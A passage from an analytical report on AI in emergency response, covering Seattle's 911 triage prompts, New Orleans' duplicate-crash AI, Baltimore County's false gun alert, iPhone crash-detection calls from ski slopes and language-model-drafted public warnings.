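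Dispatchers also had reason to distrust the alerts, since only about one in eight was right. But under the cost-loss rule, a one-in-eight chance of a cardiac arrest easily justifies another question. If each of the 2,263 false alerts that dispatchers saw took ten seconds to check, they would have taken under seven hours in total over 16 months. If the 2.6-point gain was real, dispatchers recognised about eight more arrests in return. That would be well worth the time, unless the false alerts distracted dispatchers from other emergencies.

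One possible remedy is for the alert to prompt the dispatcher to ask whether the patient's chest is rising regularly. The answer would give the dispatcher new evidence, whereas a "suspected cardiac arrest" alert gives them a conclusion to accept or reject. The trial did not compare the two kinds of alert.

The trial is out of date as a measure of the technology, because speech recognition has improved greatly since 2019. Better transcription should make the model more accurate, but it will not by itself persuade a dispatcher who doubts the model. The trial also did not use survival as its main outcome. Recognising a cardiac arrest helps only if the caller can then start compressions, so a new trial should also track what happens to the patient after the call.

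### Seattle's prompts for the nurse line

The Seattle Fire Department began working with Corti before the pandemic, when the company tested its cardiac-arrest detection on the city's calls. The two signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019. The department rebuilt its call-taking around Corti's software, marketed as Corti Triage. At first it used the AI only to check completed calls, where an error would not delay an ambulance. Staff could review only a small share of these calls by hand, while the software could quickly check many more for missed questions.

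In December 2023 the Seattle Fire Department switched on live prompts from Corti's AI. The system now processes all of the department's 911 medical calls and displays a message when it rates one as suitable for a nurse line in Texas. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told a council committee on September 8, 2026, that the prompt depends on the caller's words, pace and tone (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). The dispatcher decides whether to transfer the call, and the department does not penalise dispatchers who ignore a prompt.

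American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send an Uber to take the patient to a clinic, or order an ambulance. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that the department has used the line since 2022 to keep ambulances free for serious cases, and that Scoggins told the committee the number of calls was rising fast.

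Seattle's prompts can lead a dispatcher to lower the response to a call, whereas Copenhagen's alerts can lead to a stronger one. A false alert in Copenhagen could result in a needless question or an unnecessary ambulance. Leaving the decision to a human offers some protection, but automation bias is more dangerous in Seattle because a dispatcher who accepts a mistaken prompt removes someone who needs help quickly from the emergency queue.

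It is also harder to find out when that has happened. AMR ambulances must normally meet the city's time standards or face penalties, but in 2022 the department exempted ambulances ordered by nurses. The city does not track how long these callers wait. That year a dispatcher passed a 71-year-old caller, Pamela Hogan, to the nurse line. Her wait for an ambulance lasted over ten hours, although she rang 911 again several times. Nobody treated her, and she was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026. Hogan called before the live AI prompts existed, so her case is evidence only about the nurse line, but callers whom the AI now helps to divert go to the same line, with the same exemption and untracked waits.

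### What the department evaluated

Corti announced in 2024 that its prompts had caused a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, and attributed the figure to the department's medical director, Michael Sayre. In May 2026 a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32%. Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

Both figures measure how often dispatchers changed what they did, not whether patients were better off. A 32% increase in transfers would free crews for heart attacks and strokes if dispatchers had been sending ambulances to many people with minor complaints, but it would be harmful if the extra transfers included people who were seriously ill. To find out which happened, someone would have to follow up the extra callers and record how many later needed an ambulance, how long it took, and what happened to them.

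Some dispatchers used the nurse line far more than others, and Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would make them more consistent. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that the prompts had not done so. The result makes sense if dispatchers differ in how readily they follow advice. Suppose one dispatcher transfers 5% of calls and another 15%. With the prompts, the first, who is sceptical of them, transfers 6%, and the second, who is keen, transfers 20%. The average rises from 10% to 13%, which is close to Seattle's increase, but the gap widens from 10 points to 14.

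At the same symposium, Sayre said that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. The evidence does not support that step, because one of the two intended effects had not appeared and in 2026 the department still had no measure of patient outcomes to give the public. It also could not provide a detailed account of its payments to Corti, though the annual cost is about $260,000.

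Officials told the council in September that the University of Washington is evaluating the program's effectiveness. The researchers will need AMR's records, because the city's data stop once the call goes to a nurse. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track these ambulance waits and consider time standards for them. Some other cities with nurse lines already do both. Seattle would need AMR's consent to make the change, and the company signed a new five-year contract in 2025. The department thus gave up its best means of checking the prompts nearly two years before introducing them.

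### The 2019 warning about bias

In November 2026 The Seattle Times reported that a technology officer in the city's government had warned the Fire Department seven years earlier about AI on medical calls. The officer's memo said that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's version of the story, *Tech officer* (2026). The officer recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public. These recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to the Daily Chronicle's reprint of the investigation, *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026).

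Speech recognition makes more mistakes on kinds of speech that were scarce in its training recordings. If it mishears "chest pain" from a caller with an unfamiliar accent, a model that relies on the transcript misses the most important fact in the call. A model that also uses pace and tone can misjudge a caller whose speech is slow after a stroke, or one who sounds calm despite severe pain. If dispatchers took some groups less seriously in the past, a model trained on their decisions learns to do the same.

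None of this proves that Seattle's prompts are biased. Human dispatchers also mishear accents and misjudge tone, and a well-tested model might reduce the differences between callers. But an overall accuracy figure would not show whether the prompts are biased. To use invented numbers, if the system wrongly suggests the nurse line on 2% of calls, the error rate could be 2% for everybody, or 1.5% for 95% of callers and 11.5% for the other 5%.

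The evaluators would have to choose their sample deliberately to find such a difference. As with the interrupted transmissions in Los Angeles, finding a one-in-100 error reliably takes about 300 tries. If callers with a particular accent made up 5% of transfers, a random sample would need 6,000 transfers to include 300 from those callers. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* mentions about 7,400 transferred calls, so a random sample would have to cover most of them. Picking out the relevant calls first would take far less work. The evaluators could also have actors read the same script in different accents and compare the prompts.

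The department describes its approach to live calls as conservative and stresses that dispatchers keep "the ultimate authority". Corti says its role is to support dispatchers and its contract bars it from using Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. Neither addresses bias in its reply. A dispatcher can reject a bad prompt, but can't tell from one call whether bad prompts are more common for one group than another.

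The department used the live prompts for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. It also had not given them the assessment that Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires for some technologies. The Urbanist reports that the city's AI policy tells staff to complete a racial equity review before using AI in a new way. That requirement leaves open what should happen to uses that have already begun. Mayor Katie Wilson's office said in June that it would develop a way to reassess AI that the city had authorised earlier.

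After The Seattle Times began asking questions, an assistant chief, Chris Lombard, promised that the department would be open about its AI. The department's next Corti product, a note-taking tool, did get a public assessment and has now had more public scrutiny than the prompts used to help decide who gets an ambulance. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot of the tool, which transcribes conversations between medics and patients and extracts medical details for the patient's record. Medics tell patients about the software, and patients can refuse it. Medics also take their own notes, check the transcript before a language model processes it, and then check the result. The section on risks discusses errors in the record but not whether they are more common for some accents or disabilities, which was the subject of the 2019 memo.

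Experts quoted in November want the city to suspend the live prompts until it has completed a public evaluation. Suspension would be fairly easy, because dispatchers used the nurse line for almost two years without the prompts. It might be better to copy the Copenhagen design and hide the prompts on a random half of calls, so that researchers could compare calls with and without them, which full suspension would not allow. Such a trial is defensible only if the city first starts tracking what happens to transferred callers, and until it does, the case for suspension is stronger.

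### New Orleans and the 200-metre limit

When two cars collide on a busy road, dozens of drivers may call 911 about the same crash, and a caller with a different emergency has to wait behind them. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs New Orleans's 911 service, has used an AI tool from the company Carbyne for about two years to handle some of these duplicate calls.

According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), the tool can take a call only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It then checks whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give the caller information or an update. If not, it routes the call to a person. The agency published these limits after a newspaper headline suggested that AI would answer 911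 calls instead of humans.

Under the first condition, callers get the tool only when they would otherwise wait in the queue, which makes it much easier for the tool to do more good than harm. If it breaks down on an ordinary day, callers reach the staff as usual. The second condition limits the tool to calls from a circle of about an eighth of a square kilometre around each crash. A person reporting a house fire across town would never encounter it, however busy the call-takers were. One online commenter raised the case of someone who rings 911 and pretends to order a pizza because an abuser is listening. That caller would encounter the tool only when calling from near a crash at a busy moment.

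The limits work because ordinary software can check whether a call-taker is free and how far the phone is from the crash, so they do not depend on the AI's judgement of whether it can handle the call. A phone's estimated position can be some way from its true one, but the agency can measure how often that happens.

Inside the circle, the agency depends on the AI's judgement. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid the first crash and hits a cyclist 100 metres away. A witness calls to report a crash on the same road. The report closely matches the known incident, and if the tool treats it as a duplicate, nobody sends help to the cyclist. Someone stuck in the traffic may also have a heart attack, which is easier to distinguish from the crash if the caller gets the chance to mention it.

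Even when the tool correctly matches a caller to a crash that has already been reported, it can miss new information. The caller may know something the dispatcher does not, such as that one car is now on fire or that a child is trapped in the back. The tool should therefore check whether the caller has anything to add, as well as whether they mean the same crash.

Overall accuracy would again be a poor measure. If 95 of every 100 calls the tool takes were duplicates and five concerned something else, a program that treated every caller as a duplicate would be right 95% of the time but would fail all five people who needed a new response. Testers could learn more by playing the tool hundreds of calls about second crashes, fires, fights and medical emergencies near a known collision, and counting how many it passed to a person. In two years of use, the agency should also have collected real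 examples, which reviewers could check against later reports from the same streets.

Under the cost-loss rule, the tool should pass a call to a call-taker whenever it can't clearly classify it as a duplicate, since a true duplicate wastes perhaps half a minute of the call-taker's time and a dismissed emergency could lead to a death. The agency says it has safeguards to ensure that callers can reach a person when needed. Keeping the caller's place in the queue would be an important one, because someone who spends a minute with the AI and then joins the back of the line is worse off than without the tool.

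### AI-generated hoax calls

Swatting is making a hoax call about a shooting or another serious crime to send armed police to someone's address. Diaz (2026), in *AI is making it harder to detect fake emergency calls*, reports that people are now using AI to generate believable swatting calls. These calls are hostile inputs to the warning chain, meaning data created to make the system respond wrongly. Any AI that helps sort emergency calls therefore needs red teaming with such hoaxes.

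Such a test should measure what the software adds to the call-taker's judgement. A priority-scoring model that relies only on the caller's words would put a convincing hoax about a shooting at the top of the queue, where a real shooting belongs. The call-taker may then mistake the high score for independent confirmation, although it is based on the same words they have just heard. Several calls about the same shooting may not be independent either, because one hoaxer could have made them all.

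A program that detects fake calls would help, but it could not safely decide to ignore one. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 reported shootings are hoaxes, and that a detector catches 90% of the hoaxes but wrongly flags 2% of the real reports. It would flag 90 hoaxes and 198 real shootings, so 69% of the flagged calls would be real. Instead of dismissing flagged calls, an emergency centre could send police on every call, tell officers when a call has been flagged, and look for evidence that does not come from the caller, for example by phoning the address.

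Another reason not to reject every artificial voice is that some people who cannot speak use a device that speaks for them, and they may urgently need an ambulance or the police. A test set should therefore include genuine emergencies reported in synthetic speech as well as hoaxes. It should also include a busy period with many false calls at once. In New Orleans, hoaxes that occupied every call-taker would meet the first condition for switching the AI on, just when staff had the least time to notice its mistakes.

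## Machines that summon responders: a school gun alert and phone crash detection

Software can also start an emergency response without anyone phoning for help. Some schools use AI to search camera footage for guns, and some phones and watches automatically call 911 when their sensors detect what looks like a car crash. In October 2025, a false gun alert led armed police to handcuff a student outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, although staff had cancelled the alert a quarter of an hour earlier.

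### Two checks before the police

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, makes AI software that scans footage from a school's existing cameras for visible firearms. Baltimore County's school system introduced it in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by the following spring. The Baltimore Banner puts the contract at $2.6 million over three years. About a quarter of American school districts use AI cameras to flag weapons or fights, according to a May 2026 survey cited in SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*.

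Two groups of people check the software's findings. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring staff review anything above a set threshold and forward what they cannot dismiss. The school system's safety office then validates or cancels the alert, and notifies the police only if it validates it. Formally, this is human approval, but principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

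### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos while waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The times below come from the school system, and the number of recipients comes from Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated the incident.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police |
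| 7:05 to 7:06 | The head of school safety, a school safety manager and a police official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first patrol officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

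Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the Doritos bag. Four students sued in November 2026, alleging that police had forced all of them to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. The principal's statement to parents, quoted by KVIA, had mentioned one "individual that was searched" and other students who saw it happen.

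The system did send the principal a cancellation. The inspector general found that the principal had opened the original alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Doing this on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that they noticed the text only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that officers had cleared the grounds. The lawsuit also alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the footage.

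The school system's procedure gave the principal no part in deciding whether to call the police. Administrators were supposed to take any concern to the central safety office. But anyone can tell a police officer about a gun, and a school could hardly forbid a principal to do so. The procedure controlled how the safety office handled an alert, but not how the other recipients might respond to an alarming picture.

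### Why the cancellation did not stop the response

The alert and its cancellation reached the principal by the same route, but only the alert went further. The principal passed it to the resource officer, who passed it to the precinct. By the time it reached a patrol officer, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Nothing in that description indicated that a camera program had raised the alarm, or that three people had looked at the image and seen no gun. One of those three worked with the police department and had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the precinct heard about it.

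The school system could have prevented this by sending the alert only to the reviewers until they had decided, so that Kenwood's principal had nothing to act on. But if the reviewers did not respond, nobody else would know about the alert. In the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report by a state agency, several people receive and follow up each camera alert "for redundancy". A timer could release the alert to the principal if the reviewers had not acted within two minutes, but that is a long delay if the gun is real.

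A better change would be to put the alert's status on the picture itself. If the link had opened at 7:17 on an image with "cancelled" across it, the principal could hardly have missed it, and any screenshot sent to the resource officer would have included the word.

The inspector general made a similar recommendation, that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app, where everyone sees the same format, instead of relying on text messages. The other recommendations were to review how many people receive alerts and to train executive staff and police twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. Training is the weakest of these remedies because it depends on a frightened person remembering a procedure. The inspector general could not verify that the original training had taken place because the school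 system supplied no attendance logs.

The police could also have caught the error. Six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, enough time for someone at the precinct to ask whether the report came from Omnilert and then phone the safety office. Patrol officers should probably still set off while somebody checks, because reviewers can be wrong. But if they learn on the way that the reviewers saw no gun, they can approach a group of teenagers differently than if they expect an armed suspect.

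Later in 2025, another Omnilert alert led a police supervisor to request a search of Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, staff moved students to a supervised area while police searched the property and found no threat. The response was large for a false alarm, but officers had a place to search rather than a particular student to confront.

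### What investigators found and what the students allege

Omnilert called the Kenwood alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology. The school superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do". That is a fair description of the safety office's review, which reached the right answer in about two minutes. It is less convincing for the rest of the system, because Omnilert's monitoring staff, the first human check, had examined the image and forwarded it without catching the error. The design also included a display that could hide a cancellation.

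There was a protocol, and it caught this false alert, so the students' complaint goes too far in the other direction when it alleges that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, 2026). The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, makes a narrower claim in its press release *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), saying that the protocols were not sufficient to keep cancelled alerts from leading to an armed response. The inspector general's findings support that claim. Matthews reports that investigators found weaknesses in school procedures that allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as if they were active. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

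Accounts also differ on what triggered the alert. According to the complaint, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, and the students' lawyers say it mistook the bag of crisps for one. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near the hip and held an object that extended slightly beyond the fingers. The lawyers' explanation would lead engineers to test the software with more snack packets, while the inspector general's calls for footage of people holding all kinds of harmless objects the way they might hold a pistol.

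All four students are Black, and Allen's family suspects racial bias. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it focuses on moving objects and does not factor in race or gender. But, as with accents on Seattle's emergency calls, the software could still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people if few of them appeared in its training images. The school system could use its thousands of past alerts to compare how often false ones involved students of different races. Testing the software could not answer another question from Allen's grandfather, who asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students.

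### How often the gun alerts are right

The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives. The claim rests on more specific figures from the inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police.

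If those proportions hold throughout, 10,000 initial flags would produce 400 forwarded alerts, fewer than four of which would need the police. Some of the other alerts were not mistakes, since they showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Most of the rest reflect the same base-rate problem as smoke detection, because guns are rare in schools. A 1% chance of a gun justifies two minutes of a safety officer's time, but not sending police with guns drawn. Human review is therefore indispensable, but the low rate also makes it harder to do well, because someone who has cancelled hundreds of harmless images may cancel the real one out of habit.

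None of these figures shows how many guns the software missed. To measure that, testers would have to carry replica guns past the cameras at different distances, angles and light levels, and count how many the software flagged. Such independent evidence is scarce. The Maryland Center for School Safety surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems, four of which used AI on camera footage. It concluded that no weapon detection system is fully accurate, that a person has to verify every alert, and that no definitive research shows that such systems reduce incidents. Seven school systems reported that various kinds of detection equipment had made their schools safer, but this was their own judgement. The agency planned to gather formal evaluations of accuracy and bias for a final report due by December 1, 2026.

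### The gun that the cameras missed

On January 22, 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot two fellow students in the cafeteria, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert software did not flag the pistol.

The district and the company have explained this differently. A district spokesperson said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible, ABC 17 News reported. The company later told WPLN News that its software "simply was not present in the area of the shooting" because of the district's decision about which cameras should have it.

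These explanations can all be partly true if the nearest camera with the software was some distance away and pointed elsewhere, but they call for different remedies. Sharper cameras or a better model might detect a distant gun, and the district could extend the software to more cameras, but no camera can detect a gun inside a jacket. Partial coverage is common, at least in Maryland, where school systems typically put the software on only some of a school's cameras and pay $100 to $300 a year for each.

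A student injured by the gunman sued Omnilert and the system's installer in May 2026. The complaint alleges that the system was operating but failed to identify the handgun, and that the company did not adequately disclose how distance, lighting and camera placement limit detection. No court has established that these allegations are true.

Even prompt detection might have come too late. The gunman fired ten shots in about 17 seconds, according to Campus Alert Archive's *17 Seconds, 10 Shots, One Tweet*, an unofficial record of school alerts. Kenwood's reviewers needed one to two minutes. A system that looks for visible guns can prevent shots only if the attacker shows the weapon well before firing, or if the school locks its doors before anyone has checked the picture.

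If the pistol at Antioch was out of the camera's view, more sensitive software would not have helped and would only have produced more alerts like Kenwood's.

### Phones that call 911 from the ski slope

Apple added crash detection to new iPhones and watches in September 2022. The software combines sudden deceleration with other signs of a crash, such as a loud noise. It is AI in the sense that Apple trained it on recordings of driving and crashes. When it detects a severe crash, the device sounds an alarm and starts a countdown. After about 20 seconds, it calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with its location. The call goes ahead unless the owner cancels it, whereas the Baltimore County procedure required approval first.

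Skiers fall hard at speed, and a phone under a thick jacket is difficult to hear and harder to reach with gloves on, so skiers often failed to cancel false calls that winter. The Colorado Sun reported that skiers' devices in Summit County, Colorado, placed 71 automatic calls in one December weekend, none of them for an emergency. The New York Times reported 185 such calls to the county's 911 centre between January 13 and 22, 2023. In part of Nagano, a Japanese skiing region, the fire department received 919 calls in just over five weeks, according to press reports. Of these, 134, or about one in seven, were false, and most of the false calls came from skiers' phones.

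Such a call takes time because the line is often silent, as it would be if the owner were unconscious. The dispatcher has to call back and, if nobody answers, may have to send the ski patrol to look. If a skier notices the phone calling 911 and hangs up, the dispatcher still does not know that nothing is wrong. As at Kenwood, the person who could stop the response does not receive the information that would justify stopping it.

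### How a rare error fills one call centre

Suppose 50 million devices have crash detection and, on an ordinary day, one in a million makes a false call. That is 50 false calls a day across the country. If they were spread evenly among 6,000 emergency call centres, each centre would get one every four months, which nobody would notice.

Suppose 40,000 of those devices are on ski slopes in one county, and skiing raises their rate to one false call per 1,000 devices a day. The county's centre then receives 40 extra calls a day. The national rate rises only from 1 to about 1.8 per million, so an engineer who watched only the average would still think the product was excellent.

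The calls also arrive together, when the slopes are busiest. Imagine that ten of the 40 come in one hour, when the centre has two call-takers and normally receives ten real calls. Each call, real or false, takes three minutes on average. The standard queueing formula for calls that arrive at random gives these results:

| False calls in the hour | Share of callers who wait | Average wait across all callers |
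|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12 seconds |
| 5 | 20% | 29 seconds |
| 10 | 33% | 60 seconds |

The number of calls doubles, but the average wait grows fivefold, and people with real emergencies wait behind false calls from skiers' phones. The wait grows this much because a small centre has little spare capacity to absorb a cluster of calls. For the same reason, a software update that halved the false calls would also halve the average wait, even though it would barely change the national error rate.

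### Updates, rescues and who sets the threshold

Apple's notes for software updates in November 2022 and February 2023 list "Crash Detection optimizations" without explaining what changed. Summit County's 185 calls came after the November update, so it had not solved the problem, although some skiers had probably not installed it. Apple did not publish call counts that would show whether the February update helped. In June 2023, the 911 centre serving the Bonnaroo music festival in Tennessee asked people to turn off crash detection because dancing was triggering it. Apple left the feature on by default.

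Automatic calls are most valuable after a crash that nobody else sees, and one rescue of that kind can justify keeping crash detection despite a great many wasted calls. In December 2022 a car carrying two people fell about 300 feet into a canyon in the Angeles National Forest in California, where they had no mobile signal. Their iPhone detected the crash, they used it to request help by satellite, and a helicopter crew lifted them out. On a busy road, other drivers would have phoned within minutes.

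Apple sets the threshold for crash detection, but dispatchers answer the calls. Under the cost-loss rule, Apple should count the dispatchers' time and the delay to other callers when it weighs false calls. It has little financial reason to do so, because those burdens fall on counties and their residents. A county that buys gun detection can at least write conditions into the contract, but Summit County had no contract with Apple and could not adjust the software. It could only ask skiers to update their devices or turn the feature off.

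Ordinary software could reduce the conflict by checking where the phone is, as New Orleans does before it lets AI take a call. On a mapped ski slope, the phone could use a longer countdown and cancel the call if its owner starts skiing again, which an unconscious person could not do. Apple could then leave the feature on at ski slopes, so that it could still summon help for an injured skier whom nobody saw fall. The feature would work as it does now on roads, where it is most useful.

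## Warnings and emergency information written by language models

A language model, a program that has learned to write from enormous amounts of text, composes new wording for each message, while gun detectors and crash-detecting phones send alerts whose wording engineers chose in advance. Some emergency managers now use these models to draft warnings or make graphics for the public. Some crime-news apps use them to turn police radio traffic into phone alerts that no official has seen.

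### What hurried writers leave out

Sutton (2025) writes in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* that an alert must state who is sending it, what the hazard is, where the hazard is, when to act and what to do. Fewer than 8.5% of Wireless Emergency Alerts include all five. Jeannette Sutton, whose University at Albany team built FEMA's step-by-step alert-writing tool, presented the list to Congress in written testimony in December 2025.

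PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* gives "Fire approaching. Evacuate now" as an example of a weak alert. A reader cannot tell who sent it, where the fire is or which road is open. The recommended version names a housing development, gives a highway to take and warns that fire has already blocked another road. But it is about 400 characters long, over the 360-character limit for a Wireless Emergency Alert. Its order to leave also begins "If you are receiving this message". The Kenneth Fire alert went to all of Los Angeles County, so that phrase would have told everyone in the county to evacuate.

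Bittle explains that emergency managers write poor alerts because they use professional jargon and leave out facts they assume the public already knows. They also have to write several versions of the same warning. Older phones need a 90-character version, and broadcast messages can run to 1,800 characters, according to *Harnessing AI in aiding with emergency alerts and warnings*, an article by the consultancy Guidehouse about testing AI drafts. Social media posts and commercial calling systems have their own limits.

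A language model can turn one set of facts into all of these versions in seconds and replace jargon with everyday words. Bittle reports that hundreds of companies now market AI tools to emergency managers, and that public communication is among the uses that interest buyers most. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) divided the field into 45 kinds of task to survey what was on sale.

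### Rewriting an ammonia alert

Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, illustrate the problem with an alert about a derailed train leaking ammonia. The county and the derailment are simulated, but they consider the alert's faults typical of real alerts.

| Wording in the alert | Trouble for a resident | What the resident needs |
|---|---|---|
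| "RCEMA" | Few people know their emergency agency's initials | The county's name |
| "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT" and "NH3" | These are codes for responders and chemists | A poisonous gas is leaking |
| "MP 28.3 BNSF corridor" | Only railway staff know the mileposts | The area in danger |
| "sectors 7A & 7B" | Residents have no map of the sectors | Roads or landmarks on every side |
| "initiate SIP protocols" | "SIP" stands for "shelter in place" | Go indoors and keep the gas out |

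The alert contains all five of Sutton's elements in some form, so an official using a checklist might well approve it. But the only instruction in plain words is not to evacuate. A resident who does not recognise "SIP" would not learn to go inside, and could still be outdoors when the gas arrives. The alert is also 372 characters long, 12 over the limit.

A clearer version might read:

> Riverside County Emergency Management: A derailed train is leaking AMMONIA, a gas that can kill. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, GO INDOORS NOW. Close doors and windows. Turn off air conditioning, heating and fans. Do not drive away. Stay inside until we send an all-clear. Next update by 8:45 AM.

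This takes 314 characters. The remaining 46 should go on a northern and a western boundary, because "north of Highway 54 and west of I-49" gives only the southern and eastern ones. The original does not give the missing boundaries, so the writer would have to ask the commander at the scene.

The 90-character version is harder to write: "Deadly gas leak north of Hwy 54, west of I-49. Go inside NOW. Shut windows. Riverside Co." It has no room to mention ventilation or to tell people not to drive, and anyone who drives away may go straight through the gas. Someone who understands ammonia should approve what the model leaves out.

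The 8:45 update in the longer version is made up. A model that has learned what a good alert contains could also make one up, and a hurried official might send the alert without noticing that nobody had planned an update.

### What the experiments compared

To test the wording of warnings on the public, Sutton's team assigned 973 New Yorkers to five conditions, with about 195 people in each (Sutton, 2025, slides for emergency-service professionals). Some read messages built from the Warning Lexicon, a catalogue of hazards, impacts and protective actions that Sutton, Olson and Waugh (2023) turned into templates in *The Warning Lexicon*. Others read messages like those agencies now send. Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025) report in *The Complete Message is the Best Message* that the lexicon group understood the warning better, believed it more and felt more able to act on it. The lexicon messages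 did better even than ordinary messages that left nothing out, which fits the example of the ammonia alert.

This is good evidence for using a standard format, though nobody in the experiment was in danger. It doesn't show that AI helps, because an official can fill in a template without a model. To show what a model adds, researchers would need to give the same facts and templates to people working with and without a model, then compare how long they took and how many errors they made.

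The company Preppr has combined the lexicon with a language model. Preppr's *Project Licensing and Attributions* contains a prompt of about 31,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The prompt instructs a model to ask the official for each fact in turn, suggest phrases from the lexicon, and write at a US fourth- to seventh-grade reading level. The model produces the templates only after the official types a command. Preppr cites Miller's 2024 doctoral dissertation as a foundation for the prompt, so the PreventionWeb article's praise for AI drafting is not entirely impartial.

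Preppr's method requires the official to supply the facts, which guards against invention by the model, and it prepares templates before an emergency, when there is time to read them properly. Its quality check is less convincing because the prompt makes the model both writer and compliance reviewer, so a misunderstanding in the draft is likely to survive the review. A shared fault had a similar effect in Nevada, where one broken communications route corrupted the readings of three stations. The model also gives its drafts confidence scores, such as 98% for plain language in one example, but a false alert written in plain language would get the same score because it measures only style.

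In February 2025, researchers at the University of Texas ran Facebook adverts about preparing for weather emergencies to compare text written by AI with text written by people. Texas Connect (2025), a university publication, reports that the AI text made readers more concerned, while the human text made them feel safer. Readers also often found the AI messages more credible. Greater concern could help if it leads people to store water and plan a route, but the researchers measured engagement with the adverts, and people who click on an advert may not prepare for anything. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees each advert, so the two kinds of text may have reached different audiences.

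In an earlier phase, the team surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean in Austin. Atkinson, a researcher quoted in Texas Connect, found that trust in AI varied between groups and that people who distrust institutions were hard to recruit. The survey may therefore overstate how readily the least trusting residents would accept an AI-written warning.

### Climate RADAR's large improvement

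The most impressive numbers come from Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, a technical report on a system called Climate RADAR. The system first calculates a risk score for each region *i* at time *t*:

*R*ᵢ,ₜ = *αH*ᵢ,ₜ + *βE*ᵢ,ₜ + *γV*ᵢ,ₜ + *δS*ᵢ,ₜ

Here *H* measures the hazard, *E* the people and property exposed to it, *V* their vulnerability and *S* signals from social behaviour. The Greek letters are weights that the system estimates from past disasters. A language model then writes advice for each recipient, and software checks the advice against the score and a set of rules. If the model's confidence is too low or the advice breaks a rule, the case goes to a human operator.

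Lim tested the system on flash floods and heatwaves in computer simulations, a study with 52 participants and a pilot with a city government. The share of people who took the recommended action rose from 41.9% to 79.4% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 28.2 to 44.1 percentage points). The median response time fell from 20.3 minutes to 11.7.

These figures do not show that a model writes better warnings than a person. Lim's example of a conventional alert is "Flood risk in your area", which leaves out the sender, the time and the action to take. A well-written human alert might have achieved much of the same gain. Climate RADAR also added features such as step-by-step directions to shelters, and the headline results do not separate their effect from that of the wording. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 52, so the results are not a simple count of 52 people.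 According to the results table, they combine the pilot with the controlled study, but the table does not give the number of responses from each. Lim does not name the city or any real flood or heatwave that struck during the pilot.

One of Climate RADAR's safeguards should be tested separately. In the first two minutes, the system notifies no more than a fifth of the people at risk, and it notifies more only as the evidence grows. If Los Angeles County had been able to send its false alert this way, about eight million of its ten million residents would not have received it within two minutes, and staff cancelled the alert 47 seconds after that. In a real flash flood, however, four-fifths of the people in danger would lose two minutes of warning. A county using Wireless Emergency Alerts would have to divide the area and send the warning in stages to do the same.

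### Invented names and a false cancellation

Language models can make a warning unreliable in at least three ways. They can invent a fact, write coherent text about a situation that the software has misread, or slant the text towards what the user asked for. A proofreader can catch an invented fact by comparing the draft with reliable notes, but people usually can't detect the other two faults from the draft and its notes alone.

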